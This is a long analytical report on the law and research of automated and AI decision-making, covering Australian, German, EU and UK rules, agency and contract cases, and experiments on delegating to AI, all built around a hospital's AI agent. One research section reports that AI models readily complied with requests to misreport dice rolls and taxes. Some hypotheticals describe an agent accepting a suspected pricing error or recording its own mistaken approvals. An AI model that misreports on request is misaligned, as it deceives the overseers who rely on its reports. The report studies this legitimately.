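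In October 2026, Australia's federal ombudsman called the algorithm used in elderly care assessments unreasonable and unfair, and found no meaningful public explanation of how it turned answers into a funding level, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Since July, assessors have been able to refer wrong results to the department, but the ombudsman doubted this was enough and wanted the law to let assessors correct the results themselves.

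The government announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a general framework. The public consultation had closed in January 2025, and by early November 2026 the department had still not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức. In the meantime Chaney, an independent, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she describes it as one standard for the whole of government. The summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists these terms:

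- Agencies could not generally automate discretionary judgements, subject to some exceptions.
- They would have to assess the risks before automating a decision.
- They would have to notify affected people and explain the decision.
- Someone would have to be able to override any high-risk system.
- The public could consult a register of systems, and the ombudsman could audit them.

Under the bill, agencies would still need authority from another law for any automation. The House of Representatives was still considering it in early November.

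By contrast, the government's 2026 bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The majority in *Pintarich* found no mental process, whereas this bill would have the law treat a computer as having had one. Parliament can do that, and it would settle whether a decision exists, but it would not make the decision easier to question. iTnews quotes Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, who expects these decisions to be harder to review.

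Even when automated decisions are lawful, it can be hard for the public to know that agencies are making them. The Australian privacy regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found only four that disclosed doing so. None had published a policy on how it used the technology.

### Germany's line at discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it may choose the outcome once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of judgement when it has some freedom to decide whether a vague condition is met.

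Under a rule of this kind, the hospital's AI agent could approve a request that costs under £10,000, does not change the prescribing screens and appears on a list of standard changes. It could not decide whether a request offered good value for money, even if it judged value well. The section does not bind the hospital, and would not apply to a German public hospital's change requests either, because an administrative act must have direct legal effect outside the authority.

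The rule is easy to apply, but it encourages authorities to remove judgement from their own rules so that software can follow them. The 2025 version of OPC's note suggests a similar approach for Australia, using standard procedures that set out when the usual decision-maker would always be satisfied. This makes automation easier, but officials lose the flexibility that the law was meant to give them.

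German tax law offers a more practical safeguard. Tax offices may issue assessments automatically, but if a taxpayer writes something in a designated free-text box on the return, an official has to look at the case. The hospital could put the same box on its change-request form. A ward with an unusual reason would then reach the project manager without first being refused and having to appeal. If every ward routinely filled in the box, she would be back to reading 400 requests, so she would need to watch how often each ward used it.

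### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's main rule protects individuals and applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of their data, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

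1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

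In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave for organisations that have a person sign whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had arrived at her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the weighting a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to banks, which made the decisions themselves.

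The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into the contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. The judges also reasoned that treating only the bank's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In a 2025 Austrian case, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

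In the English student-visa case, which Butler criticised, the judges followed formal authority, while the European judges looked at what settled the outcome in practice. The European test is better for AI recommendations but harder to apply, because the Court gave no figure for how much reliance on a recommendation is too much.

Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to rank 60 nurses for 20 paid places on the project. If the project manager takes the top 20 every time, her signature would do little to keep the ranking outside Article 22. The hospital's position is much stronger if she replaces four or five names in each round for reasons she can give. A software company that scores nurses for many hospitals might itself count as the one making the decisions.

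In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three British Uber drivers whom the company had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the limited human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a passage an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2023). Italy's data protection authority also found against the delivery company Deliveroo over a system that managed more than 8,000 riders, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*.

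### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

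The bigger change is to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU rule forbids them unless one of the three exceptions applies. The British rule mostly allows them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Strict limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data. Computer Weekly published criticism of the bill for removing protections in this way.

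Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*, a law firm's guide, suggests that people who intervene should understand the model's limits and biases and know when to escalate a case. "Meaningful" could also sensibly be read as requiring Sales's conditions for lawful oversight by an official, which include the authority and competence to change the decision. A project manager with six minutes per case would probably fail either standard.

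The British approach makes it less risky for a company to admit that a system decides alone. The EU rule gives an employer a reason to have a person sign decisions, because the signature might keep them out of Article 22. Under the British rule, the employer can let the software decide and have reviewers work on the cases that people contest. That is probably a better use of reviewers' time, but it depends on people knowing that they can object, and those with the most to lose may be the least willing to complain about their employer.

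### Changes under way in the EU

The EU may move somewhat closer to the British approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The current Article 22 stays in force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a change.

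EU law is also due to become stricter. The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they recruit people, allocate work according to people's behaviour or traits, or decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers who use these systems and the companies that supply them will have to meet duties that include effective human oversight, but a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027.

The directive on platform work goes further than either law for people who work through apps such as Uber. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. A better algorithm or a later appeal doesn't satisfy this requirement, so these decisions are close to what Engin and colleagues mean by non-delegable. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to platforms, so it would not stop the hospital's own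 software from ending a freelancer's contract, though Article 22 might.

### Which project decisions the rules reach

Article 22 and its British replacement apply only if a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. The table applies these conditions to the hospital's project, assuming that an AI system makes the decisions without meaningful human involvement.

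| Decision | Do the EU and British rules apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a nurse or contractor from the project | Usually, if pay or a contract ends with it | The effect on one identifiable person is large |
| Choose staff for the project team | Often | A year's post with extra pay is significant, but a place at a two-hour workshop is not |
| Reject a sole trader's bid | Often, if the work matters to their income | A sole trader is an individual in law |
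| Reject a limited company's bid | Usually not | The rules protect people, though scoring the owner's personal credit record could bring them in |
| Roster named staff for the weekend when the system goes live | Sometimes | One weekend is probably minor, but a pattern of lost shifts is not |
| Move the launch date, drop a feature or approve a form field | No | The decision is about the work and not about an individual |
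| Change a default dose for all patients | No | It isn't a decision about any one patient, unless software then sets that patient's dose from their record |

The last row shows that these rules match the danger poorly, because the dose decision could hurt the most people but falls outside them, while a rejected bid for £15,000 of training work may fall inside. Data protection law was never meant to cover the dose, which falls under medical safety law. A hospital that built its controls around Article 22 alone would therefore miss its most dangerous decision.

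The exception for contracts is also narrower than it sounds. European regulators have accepted that a company with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to produce a shortlist. A project choosing among twelve self-employed trainers would find it hard to show the same need, because a person could read all twelve bids.

Australia takes a lighter approach for private companies. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so having a person sign off on the decision doesn't remove it. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the duty applies to companies with an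 annual turnover above A$3m and to some smaller ones, such as health service providers.

Under the regulator's guidance, a company that lets staff draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool, and uses those assessments to determine promotions, has arranged for a computer program to take part in the decision, though many managers would not recognise this as automation. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the regulator also ordinarily counts recruitment and pay decisions. Private employers have a separate exemption for many of their own employees' records, so the duty probably matters more for job applicants and contractors than for existing staff.

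The hospital's simplest precaution is to keep decisions about named people out of the AI agent's queue, as it does with changes to prescribing. Some would still get in through ordinary requests. A clinic might ask to remove a temporary worker's access to the records system. Removing it costs £50, changes one setting and meets every criterion for automatic approval. If the worker can't do the job without access, approving the request ends their place on the project.

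## Company, agency and contract law on AI decisions

Data protection law mostly concerns decisions about individuals, so it covers almost none of a project's spending. In a private hospital group, company law determines who may spend the group's money. Agency and contract law determine when a decision binds the group to an outside party, such as the supplier that builds the changes.

### From shareholders to the AI agent

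Shareholders own the company and elect its board. The board runs the business and delegates most of that power to executives, who set up the steering committee above the project manager.

Only a legal person can hold a position in a company's chain of authority. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, section 141 of the General Corporation Law requires every director to be a human being. English law allows some companies to serve as directors but requires at least one human director, and software is neither a company nor a human. An AI system therefore cannot legally be a director in either jurisdiction, even if a company announces it as a board member.

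Below the board, an AI system can do much of the work at any level without holding the position. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe this in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a guide for Australian organisations. Normally the board sets the strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules with some discretion. When AI takes over the front-line work, developers translate the managers' objectives into software that deals with the customers. Caetano and colleagues add that this is not delegation in the legal sense, because algorithms are not legal subjects.

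Their assumption that the software has no discretion is outdated, but their point about developers still holds. Whoever writes the instructions for the hospital's AI agent decides in practice what "no effect on prescribing" covers, and that person probably isn't named in the scheme of delegation.

### What directors still have to do

The leading English statement on delegation by directors came from the 1995 collapse of Barings, a London bank. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought the bank down by losing more than £800m. He controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. The government then asked a court to disqualify several of the bank's directors.

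*In Re Barings Plc* (1998) requires directors to know enough about the company's business to do their job. They may delegate functions and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise. *Barings Bank Case, Directors’ Duties* quotes the judge's warning that no universal rule determines how much supervision is enough.

The hospital group's board does not have to read approvals of form fields. If the AI agent can spend £300,000 a year on a £40m project, the board probably needs to know only that the arrangement exists, who supervises it and what would bring a problem to the board's attention. The board would need to watch an AI agent that signed £3m contracts much more closely.

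"To a reasonable extent" is harder to apply to software than to a manager with references and a work history. Tests on old requests can substitute for a record of competence, but there is no obvious substitute for evidence of integrity, so stronger controls are needed. An AI agent that both approves changes and writes the register has the same double role as Leeson had at Barings, though without his motives. If it misreads a rule, it will record the mistaken approval as correct, so someone else should check the register against the supplier's invoices.

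Directors can be liable for doing nothing. A 2009 Court of Appeal judgment about Lexi Holdings records a declaration that two directors had breached their duties by "total inactivity" and were liable for any losses this had caused. A court had already ordered another defendant to pay the company more than £41m.

A board remains responsible even when it delegates very widely. Birketts' *Kids Company and the delegation of authority*, a law firm's note on a failed charity, reports a finding that a chief executive carries out functions delegated by the board and stays under its supervision, even when the delegated authority is significant. The same reasoning would apply if an AI system decided every purchase in the group.

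Delaware law is more lenient toward directors. Section 141 protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Because everything on that list except the records comes from a person, a director who wants the protection would do better to rely on a named officer who has checked the AI system's forecast than on the forecast itself.

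Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, directors are liable for poor oversight if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Claimants must show bad faith and rarely succeed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), though, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety.

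If the AI agent overspent by £200,000, that would be an ordinary business loss, which *Caremark* claims seldom cover. But patient safety is to the hospital what food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board that lets an AI agent change clinical systems, and whose minutes never mention the effect on patients, would look a lot like Blue Bell's board.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

Agency law becomes relevant when the AI agent sends the supplier an order. A principal and a legal agent must both agree to their arrangement, and the agent then acts under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, lists in section 1.04 who counts as a person for this purpose, and the list does not include computer programs.

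Legal agency depends little on competence. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a minor who could not make a binding contract for himself can still make one as somebody else's agent. A capable fourteen-year-old could therefore be the hospital's legal agent, but even the best AI system could not. DeMott compares a program that makes transactions to a typewriter or a fax machine, an instrument whose actions count as those of whoever uses it.

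This can be harder on a company than employing someone. If an employee causes harm on a "frolic", an escapade of his own outside the job, the employer is not liable. DeMott finds no such exception for software, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The company is better off than an employer in cases of carelessness. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer took every care. Software cannot be careless in law, so an injured person may have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, setting up or checking it.

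*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to a page on the same website, the discount did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied on time, but Air Canada refused the request.

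Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description of the argument is the tribunal's, although later accounts often attribute it to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. It awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

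The ruling does not bind other courts, and the airline defended itself badly by relying on contract terms it never produced. Its argument would also have failed if a human employee had spoken to the customer, because companies are regularly responsible for what their staff tell customers.

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that treating sophisticated programs as the legal agents of their users would protect both the users and the people they deal with, because a well-developed body of law would then apply. One advantage for users is that agency law limits which of an agent's acts bind the principal.

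In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, reply that agency doctrine does not fit AI systems, because software cannot consent to the relationship. Human agents who exceed their authority may also have to perform the contract themselves, lose their pay or pay damages, but these penalties do not deter software, which has no money to lose. Desai and Riedl would keep the aims of agency law, such as loyalty and clear limits, and build them into the software and the systems it connects to. Their view is the better one while AI systems own nothing, because a supplier who lost the right to sue the hospital could sue only a program.

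### Contracts that nobody read

*Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, was decided on the basis that nobody at the tax office had made up their mind. In contract law, however, a message usually means what the other side could reasonably take it to mean, so a company gains little by showing that no employee had thought about it.

For decades, American law has explicitly allowed automated systems to form contracts. The rule is in Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under the version in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, the "electronic agents" of two parties may form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The term "electronic agent" is unfortunate because the statute's official commentary, as DeMott notes, describes such an agent as a tool.

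UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The drafters avoided the word "decision" there so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own. Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to the procedure the parties have agreed or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change who is responsible for the action under this rule.

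UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Article 7 determines whose act an order was, and other law determines what that person owes. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a Canadian legal commentary published by Slaw, reports that a new model law for Commonwealth countries is meant to make UNCITRAL's recent texts easier to adopt.

### Whose knowledge counts

Contract law sometimes releases a party who made a mistake that the other side knew about. This rule is hard to apply when two programs made the contract and no person knew of the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

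In April 2017 Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fed outside prices into its market, so most of the offers disappeared. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few offers to work from. That was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether at B2C2's price to close two customers' positions. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in thirteen trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

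The majority held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Quoine had argued that the two customers bought by mistake, but the judges held that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract. If there had been a relevant mistake, the judges would have considered what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the contract was formed, and anything the person running it learned in between. They would have asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would accept the offer, and meant to exploit that. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

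The judges' reasoning depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so they could trace the price back to the person who had chosen it. An AI agent that negotiates with suppliers may agree a price that nobody chose. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind should count but left the question to judges.

Suppose a supplier quotes a hospital £900 for work it meant to price at £9,000. The hospital's AI agent writes in its log that the figure looks like a typing error, but accepts the quote. Under the reasoning in *Quoine*, the hospital might be able to hold the supplier to the price, because the people who set up the agent neither knew of the error nor planned to exploit one. That seems wrong when the hospital's own log recorded the suspicion. A court could reasonably treat the hospital as knowing what was in its log, and the hospital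 would be wise to have the agent query prices that look mistaken.

### When the AI agent exceeds its limit

Suppose the hospital's AI agent has a £10,000 limit, but its login accepts any figure and it orders £14,000 of ordinary work. The supplier does the work without knowing about the limit.

If a human buyer had done this, the supplier would rely on apparent authority. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the third party must reasonably believe that the buyer has authority, and the belief must be traceable to something the principal did. DeMott describes two American cases with opposite outcomes. In 1917 a court held Thomas Edison's company to the fees its representative had promised some singers. He had secret instructions to pay them only out of the takings, but such terms were unheard of in the trade. In 2006 another court refused to make a company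 pay for $115,757 of scrap railcars that a man had ordered from an address on its email system. The judge remarked that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could make the same contracts as the president.

The supplier's claim is simpler when software places the order, because the order is the hospital's own act. To avoid the contract, the hospital would have to rely on the law of mistake or on a provision like Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which is optional. Under Article 8, the supplier cannot rely on an order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it. The hospital would probably fail on both points, because it set no spending limit on the login and £14,000 is not an unusual sum. The table shows how small changes in the facts could change the likely result.

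| The AI agent's order | What the supplier could see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| £14,000 of ordinary work, through an account the hospital set up | Nothing unusual | The hospital must pay |
| The same order, under a contract that requires a manager's signature above £10,000 | The limit, in writing | The hospital can refuse |
| The same order, after the hospital paid for two others above its limit | A customer that seems content with such orders | The hospital must pay, and has a weaker excuse than before |
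| £1m of the same work, a hundred times any earlier order | A figure that calls for a phone call | The hospital has a good case for refusing |

An internal limit therefore protects the hospital only if suppliers know about it or the ordering system enforces it. Desai and Riedl favour enforcement by the system, because an interface can reject large orders however the AI agent behaves. The hospital should also state the limit in its supplier contracts, in case somebody misconfigures the interface.

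If the hospital has to pay, it may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI agent. UNCITRAL's Model Law does not affect that claim, but Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service to disclaim any guarantee of perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

The law lets an AI system's act bind a company, but the system cannot itself be held liable for that act. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Article 10 of the Model Law similarly stops a party from excusing a breach of the law merely because an automated system was involved.

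These rules determine which company must pay, and that company decides who within it should be held accountable. For the £14,000 order, that could be the project manager who supervised the AI agent, the administrator who set no spending limit on its login, or the committee that approved the arrangement without asking about supervision or spending limits.

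## Experiments on how people delegate to, accept and approve AI decisions

The legal duties to supervise a delegate rest on the assumption that people who hand work to an AI system will instruct it properly and notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have tested how people behave in that position, mostly with small, artificial tasks such as reporting dice rolls or labelling photographs, so the results apply to a hospital project only with some adjustment.

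### Instructions that leave room to cheat

The way people choose to instruct a machine affects how honest they are. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result, earning one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

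In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. The table shows how many people stayed honest and gives a rough project equivalent for a manager preparing a stage-gate report.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Stayed honest | Project equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The person reported each roll | About 95% | The manager writes the report herself |
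| The machine, following a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% | "Copy each cost from the ledger" |
| The machine, trained on one of three sets of example reports | About 50% | "Write it like these earlier reports" |
| The machine, set by a dial running from "maximise accuracy" to "maximise profit" | About 15% | "Get us through the gate" |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction they had to use. Their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment, with more cheating among those who used vaguer instructions.

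None of the dial's seven settings mentioned lying, so people could ask for more money without asking for a false report. Some may not have thought through what "maximise profit" would do, although rewording the labels did not change the result. The same could happen at a stage gate, where a manager who gives an AI agent explicit rules would have to write a false one to make it understate costs. If she instead asks for the strongest case for continuing, she may get optimistic figures that she never requested and can disown later.

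Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from the AI model than from the human. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they complied. Across this dice task and a later tax task, the human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

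The human agents' scruples were a benefit here, although the economic models treat a delegate's separate aims as a drawback. The organisation loses that benefit when a machine takes over. A clerk whose manager tells him to record a safety check that nobody carried out may refuse or tell someone. The researchers tried to replace this protection with warnings to the models. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat, but an explicit ban on misreporting dice rolls, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. The hospital's software could add a line to every request that forbids the agent to mark a safety check as complete without a pharmacist's entry. However, somebody has to think of each kind of misconduct in advance to ban it.

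The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current AI agents. The effect of vague instructions is more likely to last because it is a finding about people, but its size in a project is hard to guess. Participants were strangers playing for at most 25 extra cents, with no colleagues and no auditor. A project manager has a reputation to protect, and the agent's log would preserve her instructions. But she may have far more to gain, because a failed stage gate could end her project.

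### Judging which decisions to hand over

Even honest people may hand over the wrong work. In an experiment from 2018, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, asked 449 people to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible labels each time. Some worked alone and some could pass any photograph to an AI image classifier. In a third arrangement, the classifier passed photographs to people. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives these results:

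- People alone labelled 71.7% correctly, and the AI alone 77%.
- People who could delegate to the AI reached 74%, which was not reliably better than working alone.
- The AI delegating to people reached 87%, close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the work would have achieved.

The AI estimated the chance that its best answer for each photograph was right, and passed the photograph to a person if that chance was below 71.7%, the average human score. This rule worked because the estimates were good. They averaged 76.9%, and the AI got 77 of the 100 photographs right.

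People had more trouble judging their own ability. They sensibly delegated more of the moderately difficult photographs than the easy ones, but among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label, their choices were unrelated to difficulty. A second experiment, with 453 people, found the same result and tested two ways to improve delegation. Explaining a good rule for delegating raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which could have been chance, and applying the rule automatically raised it by 2.7. People followed the rule willingly, so distrust of the AI was not the problem. *Enhancing AI Use*, by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, later studied how information about an AI system affects how often and how well people delegate to it.

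For the hospital, this favours having an AI agent refer doubtful requests to the project manager over having the project manager choose which requests to give the agent. The arrangement depends on the agent's confidence being a reliable guide to whether it is right. The image classifier's was, but the hospital would have to check this for its own agent. When the agent reports 90% confidence in its decisions, about nine in ten of them should be right. This is easy to test when the agent is deciding whether a change touches the prescribing screens, which has a correct answer, but much harder when it is deciding whether a new report is worth £4,000 to a clinic, because reasonable people disagree.

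### Whether the people affected accept the decision

The clinics that send in requests may accept or resent the agent for reasons that have little to do with how well it decides. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, measured how people judge decisions that companies make by computer. They ran nine online surveys in the United States, with 384 to 538 respondents each. Each person read 20 to 30 short descriptions of a decision and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that it was legitimate, scored from −100 to +100. The descriptions varied at random in several details, including what the program decided, whether the outcome was good for the person affected, and what check the company had on the program.

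People objected more to important decisions. With no other details given, decisions about hiring and insurance claims scored about 47 points lower than trivial ones, such as which songs to suggest. A bad outcome for the person affected also lowered the score by about 44 points, even though the same program had made the decision.

Most checks on the program did little to help, compared with simply telling people that a computer had decided. In the survey that left out the outcome, the right to appeal to a review board added 4.5 points, while an outside audit took away 3 and a human overseer and an impact assessment each took away about 6.5. Appeals mattered most after unfavourable decisions, raising their average score from −4 to 18, compared with a rise from 33 to 36 for favourable ones. When the program had partly relied on race, an appeal made almost no difference.

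The finding about human overseers conflicts with the researchers' own work on government. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin had 294 people rate computer decisions about matters such as parole, health services and potholes, and 305 people rate human ones. Adding an overseer raised ratings of the computer decisions by 11 points compared with notice alone. Computer decisions with an overseer averaged 9, while the same decisions by people averaged −9. Sanchez Velez (2025) surveyed 164 people about Dutch local government for a student thesis, *Legit or Not?*, and also found that decisions seemed less legitimate without human oversight.

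The two sets of surveys described the overseer in almost the same words, so the wording probably doesn't explain the different results. People may expect more human involvement from a government than from a company. The company surveys also included descriptions that offered an appeal, which may have made an overseer seem weak by comparison. A hospital group is a company that does public work, so neither result settles whether an overseer would reassure its wards. The evidence for offering an appeal is better, and the wards that need convincing are mostly the ones the agent refuses.

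These respondents were judging strangers' decisions, but the outcome also affected the judgments of people with something at stake. In a workplace experiment by Cui and Yasseri, teams worked under a manager whom the researchers described as human or AI, and as male, female or neither. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, report that people's ratings depended on whether they had received an award, and that those who had not rated female AI managers particularly harshly. The hospital would be wise not to give its agent a woman's name, since ward staff might then judge the same refusal more harshly.

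These findings don't show that an AI system is entitled to decide. Martin and Waldman state that they measured perceptions and were not defending the practice. If a good outcome makes a decision seem 44 points more legitimate, the score partly measures how pleased people are with the result, which doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them. Survey participants also only read a sentence about appeals, so a hospital that announced an appeal board and then rejected every appeal might get the same increase in perceived legitimacy at first.

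People can even be more cooperative when they don't know they are dealing with software. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which software was better than people at getting strangers to cooperate in a repeated game, until the researchers revealed that it was software. If the hospital cared only about getting the agent's refusals accepted, it would do best to sign them with a human name, which would deceive the wards.

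Compliance is even weaker evidence, because staff may follow a system they distrust if the rules leave them no choice. They might send four hundred requests a year through the agent only because the old form is gone. The hospital should still measure acceptance, because wards that reject the agent may route requests around it. It should measure acceptance separately for wards whose requests the agent refused and wards whose requests it approved.

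### Adding a person to an AI decision

Many organisations respond to doubts about an AI system by having a person approve what it proposes. Whether this improves decisions depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

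When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different materials. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it do not.

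Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for a hospital that hopes showing its project manager the agent's reasons will make them a better reviewer.

In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is the usual arrangement for approvals, and it may be part of the problem. In the photograph experiment, people answered without seeing the AI's answers, and the researchers used the human answer only where the AI was unsure. That combination beat an AI that was better than the average person. The experiment can't separate the effect of independent answers from the effect of using human answers only where the AI was unsure, because it changed both at once.

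These experiments mostly measured accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Suppose the project manager reviews all the agent's approvals, eight of which are wrong. If she catches four but mistakenly overturns eight good ones, errors rise from eight to twelve. The review could still be worthwhile, because a bad approval may harm a ward, while a wrongly rejected form field causes a delay. In the earlier review-cost calculation, catching half the errors gained the hospital £8,000 a year, so eight mistaken rejections would cancel the gain only if they cost £1,000 each.

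The experiments predate current AI agents, and their results varied widely. The participants were doctors in some and students or paid online workers in others. As AI systems improve, though, there will be more tasks on which a person's approval makes the results less accurate. The hospital should find out early which kinds of request its project manager judges better than the agent, and use her time on those.

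### Time, volume and what reviewers catch

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that proper review is possible only if the number of items, multiplied by the time each needs, is no more than the reviewer's available time. When organisations assign more than that, reviewers usually keep up by looking less closely. The paper's evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

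Hurried review also makes the error register misleading, because missed errors are not recorded. If the project manager had less time and caught a fifth of the agent's eight bad approvals a year instead of half, the register would show one or two errors instead of four. A steering committee that read only the register would think the agent had improved.

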